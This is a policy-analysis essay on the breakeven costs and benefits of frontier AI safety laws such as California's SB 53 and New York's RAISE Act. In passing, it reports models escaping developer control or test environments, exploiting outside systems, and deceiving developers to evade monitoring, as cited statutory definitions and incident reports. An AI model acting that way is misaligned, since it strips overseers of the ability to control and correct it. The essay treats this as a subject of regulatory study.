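Neither the estimates from Rinehart's models nor those from the Bureau clearly separated new work from work that companies already do. That distinction could change the estimated cost by a large factor. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said it "will not require many changes" for the vast majority of AI companies. Sponsors of SB 53 called its requirements minimal compared with what large developers were doing voluntarily.

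Suppose a developer would spend 2,000 hours a year on safety reports without a law and 2,500 with one. The law adds 500 hours. An analyst who asks only how long the reports take will get an answer of 2,500 hours and overstate the law's cost fivefold.

The benefits need the same correction, as with the chemical plants that would have bought some sensors anyway. Only the law's effect on developers that would otherwise do less, now or later, counts as a benefit. Bores made this argument, saying that the act would remove the economic incentive to cut corners or abandon a safety plan.

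Overlapping laws raise a similar problem. If California already makes a developer publish a safety plan, the company can reuse most of it for New York. If complying with each law alone would take 2,000 hours but complying with both would take 2,600, an analyst who adds the separate estimates gets 4,000. But small differences between the laws, such as different deadlines for reporting the same incident, create work that neither estimate includes.

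### Why California's privacy rules are a poor benchmark

California's privacy rules often appear in discussions of what AI regulation costs, because the state has published dollar estimates for them. It estimated that initial compliance with the original privacy law would cost about $55 billion. For the more recent rules that Rinehart examined, the state's economists expected a first-year cost of $3.4 billion: $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits, $835 million for automated decisions, $369 million for updates to existing duties and $207 million for risk assessments. They expected the yearly cost to fall to between $464 million and $927 million after that.

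The privacy rules cover up to 52,326 businesses, including many that only use software built by others, so the $3.4 billion cost averages about $65,000 per business. A frontier AI law might cover fifteen companies. Even if each needed the full 2,810 hours that Rinehart estimated using models for the RAISE Act, the total cost at a lawyer's wage would be $4.2 million in the first year, about 1/800 of the figure for the privacy rules.

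Rinehart called the state's assessment of its privacy law a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost in other settings. That makes some sense for Colorado's AI law, which has similar provisions and covers many ordinary businesses, but none for a law about the largest models. Applying the estimate of billions of dollars to a frontier law would overstate its paperwork costs several hundred times. It would also focus on the wrong kind of cost, since most of the privacy law's cost comes from the number of firms it covers.

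Rinehart's ten-year totals also need correcting, because they seem to be about ten times too high. He used the state's figures and a 2% discount rate to estimate that the risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the top of the state's range is $207 million in the first year and $62 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to only $765 million before discounting. For automated decisions, the same calculation gives at most about $3.1 billion, while Rinehart's total is $18 billion to $28 billion. The totals he calculated from the language models' hours seem to be too high by about the same factor. This mistake doesn't affect the hourly estimates, but it does affect his figure of $74 billion for the risk assessments.

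### Companies that leave and products that disappear

Opponents of frontier AI laws usually worry less about paperwork than about what companies will stop doing. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, published a report on the bill on its website, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). The report predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. Encina said the loss was difficult to quantify, and instead described how much California had to lose: 111,259 jobs, $24.0 billion in yearly wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

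Those numbers cover a much larger group than AI developers: a statistical category for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology. The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also thousands of laboratories to which SB 1047 would not have applied. To estimate the bill's cost, an analyst would need to know how many of these jobs the bill would eliminate, and Encina gave no figure.

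The cost would also depend on where the jobs went. Encina thought companies might prefer to move to other states, where costs are lower. California would then lose tax revenue, but most of the wages would still go to Americans. If companies with a $240 million payroll moved to Texas, an analyst counting costs to the whole country would include little more than the expense of moving and the lost advantages of being near other AI firms.

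The British government commissioned a more systematic study from the consultancy Frontier Economics before it decided how to regulate AI. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) started from a baseline of no new AI rules and compared it with two options, creating a central AI regulator or having existing regulators cover AI risks in their own sectors. The consultants modeled how each option would affect the value of the British AI market through banned products, compliance costs, customers' trust and investors' uncertainty. They also estimated what regulators would spend and what other firms would pay to comply when they built AI for their own use.

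Bans reduced the value of the market far more than any other measure. Greater trust could offset some of the losses, though the consultants had little evidence on this. They thought the full effect on the economy might be larger than their figures, because other industries rely on AI and because they had left out research and development.

Frontier Economics also wrote that it was "not possible, at the moment, to quantify" the benefits of preventing harm, and discussed those benefits in words. The harms it had in mind included social manipulation and discrimination, which are easier to observe than catastrophes from frontier models. Prohibition was the most expensive measure, but Frontier Economics also called it the main tool for preventing harm, so it may also do the most good. To keep readers from concluding on cost alone that bans are the worst option, the consultants told them to consider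 the cost estimates and the discussion of benefits together.

A fall in market value is also different from a cost to society. Suppose a ban removes a product that earns £100 million a year and costs £90 million to make. Its owners lose £10 million of profit, and the staff and computers that made it can do something else. Customers lose whatever the product was worth to them beyond its price, which could be almost nothing if a good substitute exists, or far more than £100 million if none does. An analyst who uses £100 million as the cost in a breakeven calculation could therefore overstate or understate the true cost.

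### Delay and concentration

Delaying a model's release could easily cost more than paperwork. If a new model is worth $2 billion a year more to its developer and customers than the one it replaces, a two-week delay would cost about $77 million. That is roughly 270 times the highest estimate of one developer's paperwork costs under the RAISE Act.

The expected delay depends on the law. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases a model, so the report delays the release only if the developer hasn't finished it by then. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A shortage of auditors could have delayed safe models as well as dangerous ones.

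Safety laws work partly by causing delays. If tests show that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer spends two weeks fixing this, the delay costs $77 million but may be worth it. An analyst should count the delay as a cost and the reduced risk as a benefit. An estimate that counts only hours of work leaves out both, and so omits the law's most important consequence.

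A fixed cost also takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. At $283,000, the top RAISE estimate is about 0.06% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 14% for a startup that earns $2 million. Legislators have responded by exempting smaller companies. Encina doubted that the exemption in SB 1047 would keep protecting them, and quoted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which said it was unclear which expenses counted toward the $100 million threshold. Encina also warned that more startups would pass the bill's computing threshold as computers improved. But the bill covered a company that trained a model from scratch only if it passed both thresholds, and cheaper computing makes the $100 million one harder to reach.

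Companies just below a law's threshold may choose to stay there, and investors may avoid startups that might cross it. If this made the industry less competitive, prices could rise. Most of a price rise is a transfer from customers to the remaining developers, so it belongs in an account of who gains and loses. The cost to society comes from customers buying less and products not being built. This cost has not been quantified for a frontier AI law in any estimate so far.

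### Could AI do the compliance work?

All the estimates in hours assume that people do the work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), two lawyers who usually disagree about how much AI regulation is desirable, argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will soon do much of it cheaply. They expect these systems to run safety tests, write up the results, watch for incidents and report them to regulators.

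O'Keefe and Frazier's argument is a forecast, not a measurement of savings at any company. It is strongest for administrative costs, such as gathering records and filling in forms, and weaker for what they call substantive costs, which come from changing the product itself. They give the example of nuclear power, where extra quality requirements account for an estimated 23% of what plants pay for concrete and 41% of what they pay for steel. Software that fills in forms would not reduce those costs. The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects the burden of compliance to shrink almost to nothing, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more of it will remain.

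The saving from automation depends on how much of the total cost comes from reporting. If a developer spends $300,000 a year on reports and $700,000 on extra testing and security, automating 90% of the reporting work lowers the total by 27%. If delay costs the developer another $10 million, the saving is less than 3%.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators could write a law now with an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. This would also help smaller firms, which find compliance harder to afford. But lower future costs don't by themselves justify waiting. Suppose a law would cost $10 million a year today and $2 million a year from 2029. Waiting until 2029 is worthwhile only if the law would prevent less than $10 million of harm a year before then.

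If reports become cheaper to produce, there could also be more of them. California's Justice Department planned for eight staff, who could not read ten times as many reports without automation. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulators would need automation too. Otherwise, a law could become cheaper for developers but produce less useful information.

### Costs published without benefits

Few of these cost figures come with an estimate of the harm prevented, and none comes with a breakeven value. Readers have to weigh the costs against the benefits themselves, and each figure is easy to misread in a different way.

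| Estimate | What it measures | Breakeven value | What readers may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's budget analysis of SB 53 | State spending of about $2 million a year, plus CalCompute | None | The law costs $2 million a year |
| Commerce proposal | 5,000 hours of reporting | None | Frontier AI regulation is almost free |
| Rinehart on the RAISE Act | Language models' guesses at hours for an early draft | None | New York's law costs each developer one employee |
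| California's privacy rules | Compliance by up to 52,326 businesses | None in Rinehart's account | A frontier AI law would cost billions |
| Encina on SB 1047 | Size of an industry that includes AI companies | None | The bill would have destroyed $24 billion in wages |
| Frontier Economics | Changes in the value of the British AI market | None in the summary | Bans are the worst option because they cost the most |

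The figures can't be added together, because they measure hours, state spending, payrolls and market value, which partly overlap and still leave out some costs. To estimate the cost of SB 53 for a breakeven calculation, an analyst would start with the state's $2 million, add the cost of the extra hours that developers work because of the law, and then add the cost of any delay or lost products. Only the state's spending has a decent official figure.

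Leaving out an estimate of a law's benefits can make the law look worse than it is, because readers tend to treat a missing figure as zero. It can also make a cheap law look better than it is. At a lawyer's wage, the hours fifteen developers would spend complying with the RAISE draft in the first year would cost at most $4.2 million, which is less than the value agencies put on preventing one expected death. Preventing less than one expected death would therefore cover that cost, but a law that only produced reports nobody read would not achieve even that.

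## What a frontier AI law would have to prevent

The breakeven value of a frontier AI law can range from a few chances in a million to an impossible 10,000 percentage points, depending mainly on what the law makes developers do and how large a disaster the analyst assumes. Two hypothetical laws show why the range is so wide. One requires developers to publish safety information, and the other delays their new models.

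### The harm that the statutes name

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk identically, according to Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

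- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human intervention
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that other American frontier bills set similar thresholds. The European Union also counts damage to infrastructure, people's rights and the environment.

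The thresholds in the definition differ widely in dollar value. At $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths equal a loss of $685 million. Assuming a serious injury is valued at a tenth as much as a death, 50 injuries equal about $69 million. All of the thresholds are minimums, and a real disaster could be much worse. The $1 billion figure is therefore a convenient reference point but a poor guide to the average loss.

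### A law that requires disclosure

If ten developers each spent 2,810 hours a year complying, at $100.61 an hour, the total cost would be about $2.8 million a year. The hours are the highest of the language models' first-year guesses for an early draft of the RAISE Act, and the wage is the one California's economists used for a lawyer. The estimate also assumes that there are ten developers and that compliance takes as long in later years as in the first.

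If a disaster costs $1 billion, the law has to lower its yearly probability by 0.28 percentage points to break even, which means preventing one disaster about every 350 years. If a disaster costs $1 trillion, equivalent to about 73,000 deaths, lowering the yearly probability by 3 in a million is enough.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost | Reduction needed for a $1 billion loss | Reduction needed for a $1 trillion loss |
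|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.8 million | 0.28 points | 3 in a million |
| Only a fifth of the hours are new work | $0.6 million | 0.06 points | 0.6 in a million |
| The state spends $2 million a year on enforcement | $4.8 million | 0.48 points | 5 in a million |
| Outside lawyers do the work at $1,000 an hour | $28 million | 2.8 points | 28 in a million |
| The law also delays one model a year by two weeks | $80 million | 8 points | 80 in a million |

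The size of the loss matters most, since it changes the answer a thousandfold. The important cost assumption is that the law causes no delay. The last row uses the earlier figure of $77 million for a two-week delay. SB 53's reports need not delay a model, but the law also requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, and under those plans they might have to postpone a model that fails a test.

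### A law that delays new models

Now suppose a law delays new models at a one-off cost of $100 billion. No bill has this price, but a delay could cost that much. If a year of frontier progress is worth $200 billion to developers and their customers, a six-month delay would cost $100 billion.

To break even on its $100 billion cost, the law has to lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 10 percentage points, or of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 point. If each disaster would cause a $1 billion loss, the law would have to prevent a hundred of them. Because the cost is one-off, the percentage-point reductions apply to the total probability over however many years the law has an effect. If it gives ten years of protection, $100 billion is equivalent to $14.2 billion a year at a 7% discount rate, so the law would have to lower the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by about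 1.4 points.

Halving the cost of the delay changes this result as much as doubling the loss would. The disclosure law costs so little that an analyst could misjudge its cost by a factor of ten and still reach the same conclusion for a $1 trillion loss. For the delay law, a tenfold error would change the requirement from 10 percentage points to 1 or 100.

Delaying a disaster also brings little benefit unless people make good use of the extra time. If there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, postponing it by six months saves only about $1.5 billion at a 3% discount rate.

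*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with two kinds of danger. One builds up each month a powerful model is in use, and the other comes from each advance in capability, however slowly it happens. Slowing research increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. It lowers the total only because safety researchers have longer to learn before each advance.

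In Gan's model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on, without slowing capability research, cut the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% on a more optimistic starting assumption. Also slowing capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. If that is roughly right, a law that funds safety research is better value than one that only causes delay, though slowing research becomes more attractive in the model as customers give up more. Gan calls the numbers a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, so they aren't evidence that a real law would lower the risk by 11 or 24 points.

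### What forecasters expect

The required reductions mean little without a baseline risk. Several groups have published forecasts, but they define a catastrophe differently.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event | 62% by the end of 2050 |
| Superforecasters, mid-2026 | The same | 70% by the end of 2050 |
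| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | By 2030, 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid |
| 272 experts, published 2026 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses, or comparable intangible harm | 21.5% over five years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, with no date |

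The first three rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which also surveyed the public and found a lower figure, 35%, for the smaller event. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting world events. The fourth row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the 21.5%. The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a Harvard audience whose median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

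A 62% chance by the end of 2050 averages about 4% a year. If each disaster costs $1 billion, the disclosure law would break even by removing 7% of that risk. But the forecast and the statutes cover different events. The forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and military systems, some of which the statutes would exclude, but the statutes count property damage from $1 billion, while the forecast counts it only from $100 billion. If a quarter of the forecast risk falls under the statutory definition, and events outside the forecast add no risk, the law would have to remove 28% of the risk the statutes cover to break even.

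The expert groups also disagree by more than their definitions seem to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their event, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% gives about 16%. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% over about the same period for an event that sounds much harder to reach, with a death threshold of a million instead of 50. Intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, may account for some of the gap, and differences in who agrees to join a panel on AI risk may account for more.

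Individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. The people listed don't all mean the same thing by "doom", but differing definitions can't fully explain a gap this large.

An analyst who combines such forecasts also has to choose between the median and the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Breakeven analysis depends on the expected loss, so the mean is the natural choice if she considers every respondent equally credible. If she thinks the highest answers are careless, she should exclude them and explain why, because switching to the median has much the same effect but leaves her reason unstated.

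For the largest disasters, the speed of AI progress matters more than which expert one believes. If 10% of Americans died, the loss at the standard value of life would be about $466 trillion. The delay law would then break even if it reduced the risk of such a disaster by 0.021 percentage points.

| Forecast | Baseline risk | Share of it that the delay law must remove |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | 27% |
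| By 2030, rapid progress | 1% | 2.1% |
| By 2050, slow progress | 1% | 2.1% |
| By 2050, rapid progress | 5% | 0.4% |

Slow progress here means AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Anyone who expects rapid progress should find the delay law fairly easy to justify, provided that the delay lowers the risk of mass death.

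Forecasts of how much a law would achieve are much rarer than forecasts of risk. The Delphi panel came closest, because it also estimated the risks if organizations and governments made what MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to address them. The probability for dangerous capabilities still stayed above 10%, so those efforts together lower it by less than 11.5 points over five years. A delay law that needs a 10-point reduction to break even would have to achieve nearly as much on its own as that upper limit for all the efforts combined, which is much less plausible than a 1-point reduction.

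MIT adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks, and concludes that much more action is required. A large risk is a good reason to look for measures that work, but it does not show that a particular law would work or that its cost is reasonable.

Governments may also act without a new statute. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a regulator would have held a model back anyway, the delay law costs less and prevents less than it seems to.

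### How much would it be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) asked what share of national income people should give up to lower the risk that AI kills everyone, rather than starting with the cost of a law.

The argument starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $85,000. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of output to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones thinks many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

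The model then needs an estimate of what the money buys. Let δ be the risk without any spending, φ the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ the share of that removable part that one full year of national output would eliminate. After people have spent y years' worth of output, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^y

Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, with φ and ξ both at 0.5. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, optimal spending is 8.3%. Across 10 million runs with randomly chosen assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

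A breakeven check does not support the main result. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. To cover its cost, the program would have to lower the risk by 1.34 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk. This seems to be because the model compares ten years of spending with the loss of a single year's consumption.

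The spending is easier to justify if the risk is higher. Suppose the risk is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, and the nation spends 1% of output a year. The cost over a decade is $8,500 a person. By Jones's formula, the risk falls by about 0.17 percentage points, which is worth $16,700 a person. So a large program can still be justified, but mainly for people who put the risk at several percent or believe that money reduces it more effectively than Jones assumed. Nobody has measured φ or ξ, which take the place of the number that breakeven analysis leaves open.

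### Scenario writers and underwriters

Forecasters can give a probability only for an event that somebody has thought to describe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the main obstacle to estimating AI risk. A regulator who approves a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but she knows what liver damage is and what it costs. With frontier AI, analysts cannot list what might go wrong. They also tend to assume that nothing can happen that is worse than what has already happened.

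Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work between two groups. One writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes each and what might have stopped it. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Officials then combine the results, and the groups start again. Over time, the groups think of some disasters that no one had imagined before, which the underwriters can then assess.

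The underlying mathematics comes from insurance, and amounts to the p × L of an ordinary breakeven calculation with one term for each scenario.

To apply the method to a law, an agency would ask the underwriters to price each scenario with and without the law. Suppose they think a disclosure law would lower the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack on the payments system from 0.5% to 0.45%, and the chance of a $2 trillion engineered outbreak from 0.01% to 0.0098%. The first reduction is worth $10 million a year and the second $4 million. The total is five times a cost of $2.8 million, and critics can see that most of the benefit comes from the payments scenario.

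Carpenter and colleagues want the groups to be independent, so that the people who invent a disaster scenario do not also decide how likely it is. They expect the method to calm some fears as well as raise others, because an implausible story looks weaker once someone has to spell out every step. It may, but vivid detail can also make a story more convincing than it should be.

Their precedent is a federal program on terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the southwest. This is a good model for writing scenarios, but the insurers had to estimate only their losses if the bomb went off, not the probability that it would. The precedent doesn't help with estimating probability, which for AI is harder than estimating damage.

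Underwriters might assess the risk of an AI catastrophe more carefully if they had money at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a specialized insurer they jointly own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but his reasoning helps explain why a safety law could have an effect. A developer with $50 billion of assets can lose no more than that. If it caused a $1 trillion disaster, other people would bear at least 95% of the loss, so the developer has too little reason to prevent one.

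### From a published plan to a prevented disaster

SB 53, the disclosure law, makes large developers publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These requirements can prevent a disaster only if a developer finds a problem or has one to hide, somebody notices, the developer changes what it does, and the change works.

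Verifying compliance is the weakest step. ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to do this and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but the facts seem to support its objection. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any specific test. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments limited SB 53's whistleblower protections to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming may have no protection under the law.

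The penalties are small too. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, while a two-week delay to an important model could cost $77 million on the assumptions used earlier. A developer that cared only about money would pay the fine. But a developer that broke a published promise could also lose customers, staff and goodwill in the legislature, and these losses probably matter more than the fine.

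Suppose 40% of the risk comes from problems that disclosure could reveal, somebody notices half of those, the developer acts on 30% of what people notice, and that action works half the time. Multiplying these four guesses gives a reduction of 3% of the baseline risk. If the baseline risk is 1% a year, the law lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, about a tenth of what it needs to break even if a disaster costs $1 billion. With the forecasters' 4%, the law breaks even if the average disaster costs about $2.4 billion. If a disaster costs $1 trillion, the law breaks even at a baseline risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

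So the disclosure law's value depends on rare, very large disasters unless each step works better than this. Illinois's recently approved frontier law also requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York considered and dropped. In the example, if evaluation raised the chance that somebody notices a problem from 50% to 90%, the law's effect would rise from 3% to 5.4%. The benefit of those extra 2.4 percentage points would have to cover the evaluators' fees.

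Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to confirm these effects by counting them, but smaller events are more frequent. The laws' definition of a serious incident includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk. California must publish a yearly summary of incident reports. Suppose it lists 40 incidents in one year and 36 in the next. That drop could easily be chance, since a count of 40 normally varies by six or so. The number might also rise because developers are getting better at noticing incidents. Investigators would learn more by following individual reports to see whether anyone fixed the fault and whether it came back.

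Comparing states will not help much. New York requires most reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but developers sell the same models in both states, so Californians also get any benefit from New York's deadline.

### What the reports are worth to later lawmakers

Much of the benefit may come from better decisions later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommended more disclosure and a system for reporting harm after models are in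 use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Analysts can estimate the value of such evidence. Suppose lawmakers considering the $100 billion delay law think there is a 20% chance that the danger is high, in which case the law would prevent $300 billion of harm, and an 80% chance that it is low, in which case the law would prevent only $10 billion. The expected benefit is $68 billion, so without better evidence they should reject the law. If they could find out which case they were in, they would adopt the law only when the danger was high. That would give them a 20% chance of a net gain of $200 billion, so perfect information is worth $40 billion on average.

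The disclosure law could be worth its cost even though developers' reports would be imperfect. One year of the law costs $2.8 million, so it breaks even if it gives lawmakers about a 1 in 14,000 chance of recognizing a high danger that they would otherwise have missed.

The same reports could also mislead them. If an alarming but unrepresentative incident persuades lawmakers to adopt the delay law when the danger is low, they waste $90 billion. Let h be the chance that the reports lead them to adopt it when the danger is high, and q the chance when it is low. The reports are worth

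$40 billion × h − $72 billion × q

before their cost, so they do harm overall if q is more than about 56% of h. A pile of frightening anecdotes could fail this test. Reports that let officials tell a serious fault from a trivial one are much more likely to pass, which is why Ziosi and colleagues' concern with how detailed safety plans should be, and how officials should sort incident reports, is more than an administrative matter.

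California has already begun work on costlier rules. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which came in November, include mandatory standards, independent testing throughout development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

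Supporters of disclosure hoped for this sequence, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 led to the new proposals. The governor's office points to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, but lawmakers might have heard about those without the law. Crediting SB 53 would require finding a decision that changed because of a report the law required. The new proposals could also cost far more than paperwork, so each needs its own breakeven value.

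### How either side can bend the arithmetic

The disclosure law would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 3 in a million. This doesn't show that the law would achieve even that much, for the reasons that apply to any negligible probability. Supporters should be able to say which published fact would lead which person to do what. If they can, the low threshold is strong support for the law. Without that explanation, lowering the threshold to 3 in a billion wouldn't strengthen the case.

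She could also mistakenly use the $2.8 million reporting cost as the whole cost of a law that lets a regulator block releases, though the hours spent on forms are a trivial part of that law's cost. An opponent can make the opposite mistake by attributing to a disclosure law the whole $100 billion cost of a delay it does not impose. Both mistakes compare the cost of one law with the benefit of another.

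Choosing the loss after seeing the cost is harder to catch, because the arithmetic is correct whichever loss the analyst picks. The delay law looks absurd if it has to prevent a hundred disasters at the statutory minimum of $1 billion each, but a bargain if it only has to cut the risk of one American in ten dying by 0.021 percentage points. An analyst can choose between these losses by asking which disasters the law's duties would interrupt. A rule about securing computer systems could be tested against the cost of large cyberattacks, and a rule about help with biological weapons against the cost of outbreaks. An analyst who fixes those losses before working out the cost has less room to pick one that suits her.

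Supporters of the delay law may also overlook the deaths that AI might prevent. About three million Americans die each year. If better models would lower that by 1%, a six-month delay would lead to about 15,000 more deaths. Those lives would be worth $205 billion, twice the assumed cost of the law. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) considered cautious people who would accept at most a 2% chance that AI kills everyone in return for much faster economic growth. He argued that they should accept about a 25% chance if AI would also halve death rates, because for them dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI.

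That result depends on AI delivering the cures and on giving no weight to people not yet born, who would lose everything in an extinction and gain nothing from today's cancer patients living longer. It also compares having AI with not having it, whereas a six-month delay would only postpone the cures by six months. If that time makes the technology safer, people get both the cures and a safer technology.

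AI might also prevent other catastrophes, by speeding up vaccines or spotting an outbreak early. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts do not seem to expect much of this. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast is a 15% chance this century of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If progress is slow, they put the AI risk at 2% and attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI, which also leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians is crude, but it suggests that these experts think rapid progress would increase the risk from AI without much reducing other risks. Supporters of a delay law would need to explain how the delay prevents catastrophes, and opponents who argue that it would cause more than it prevents would need to explain how AI would stop them.
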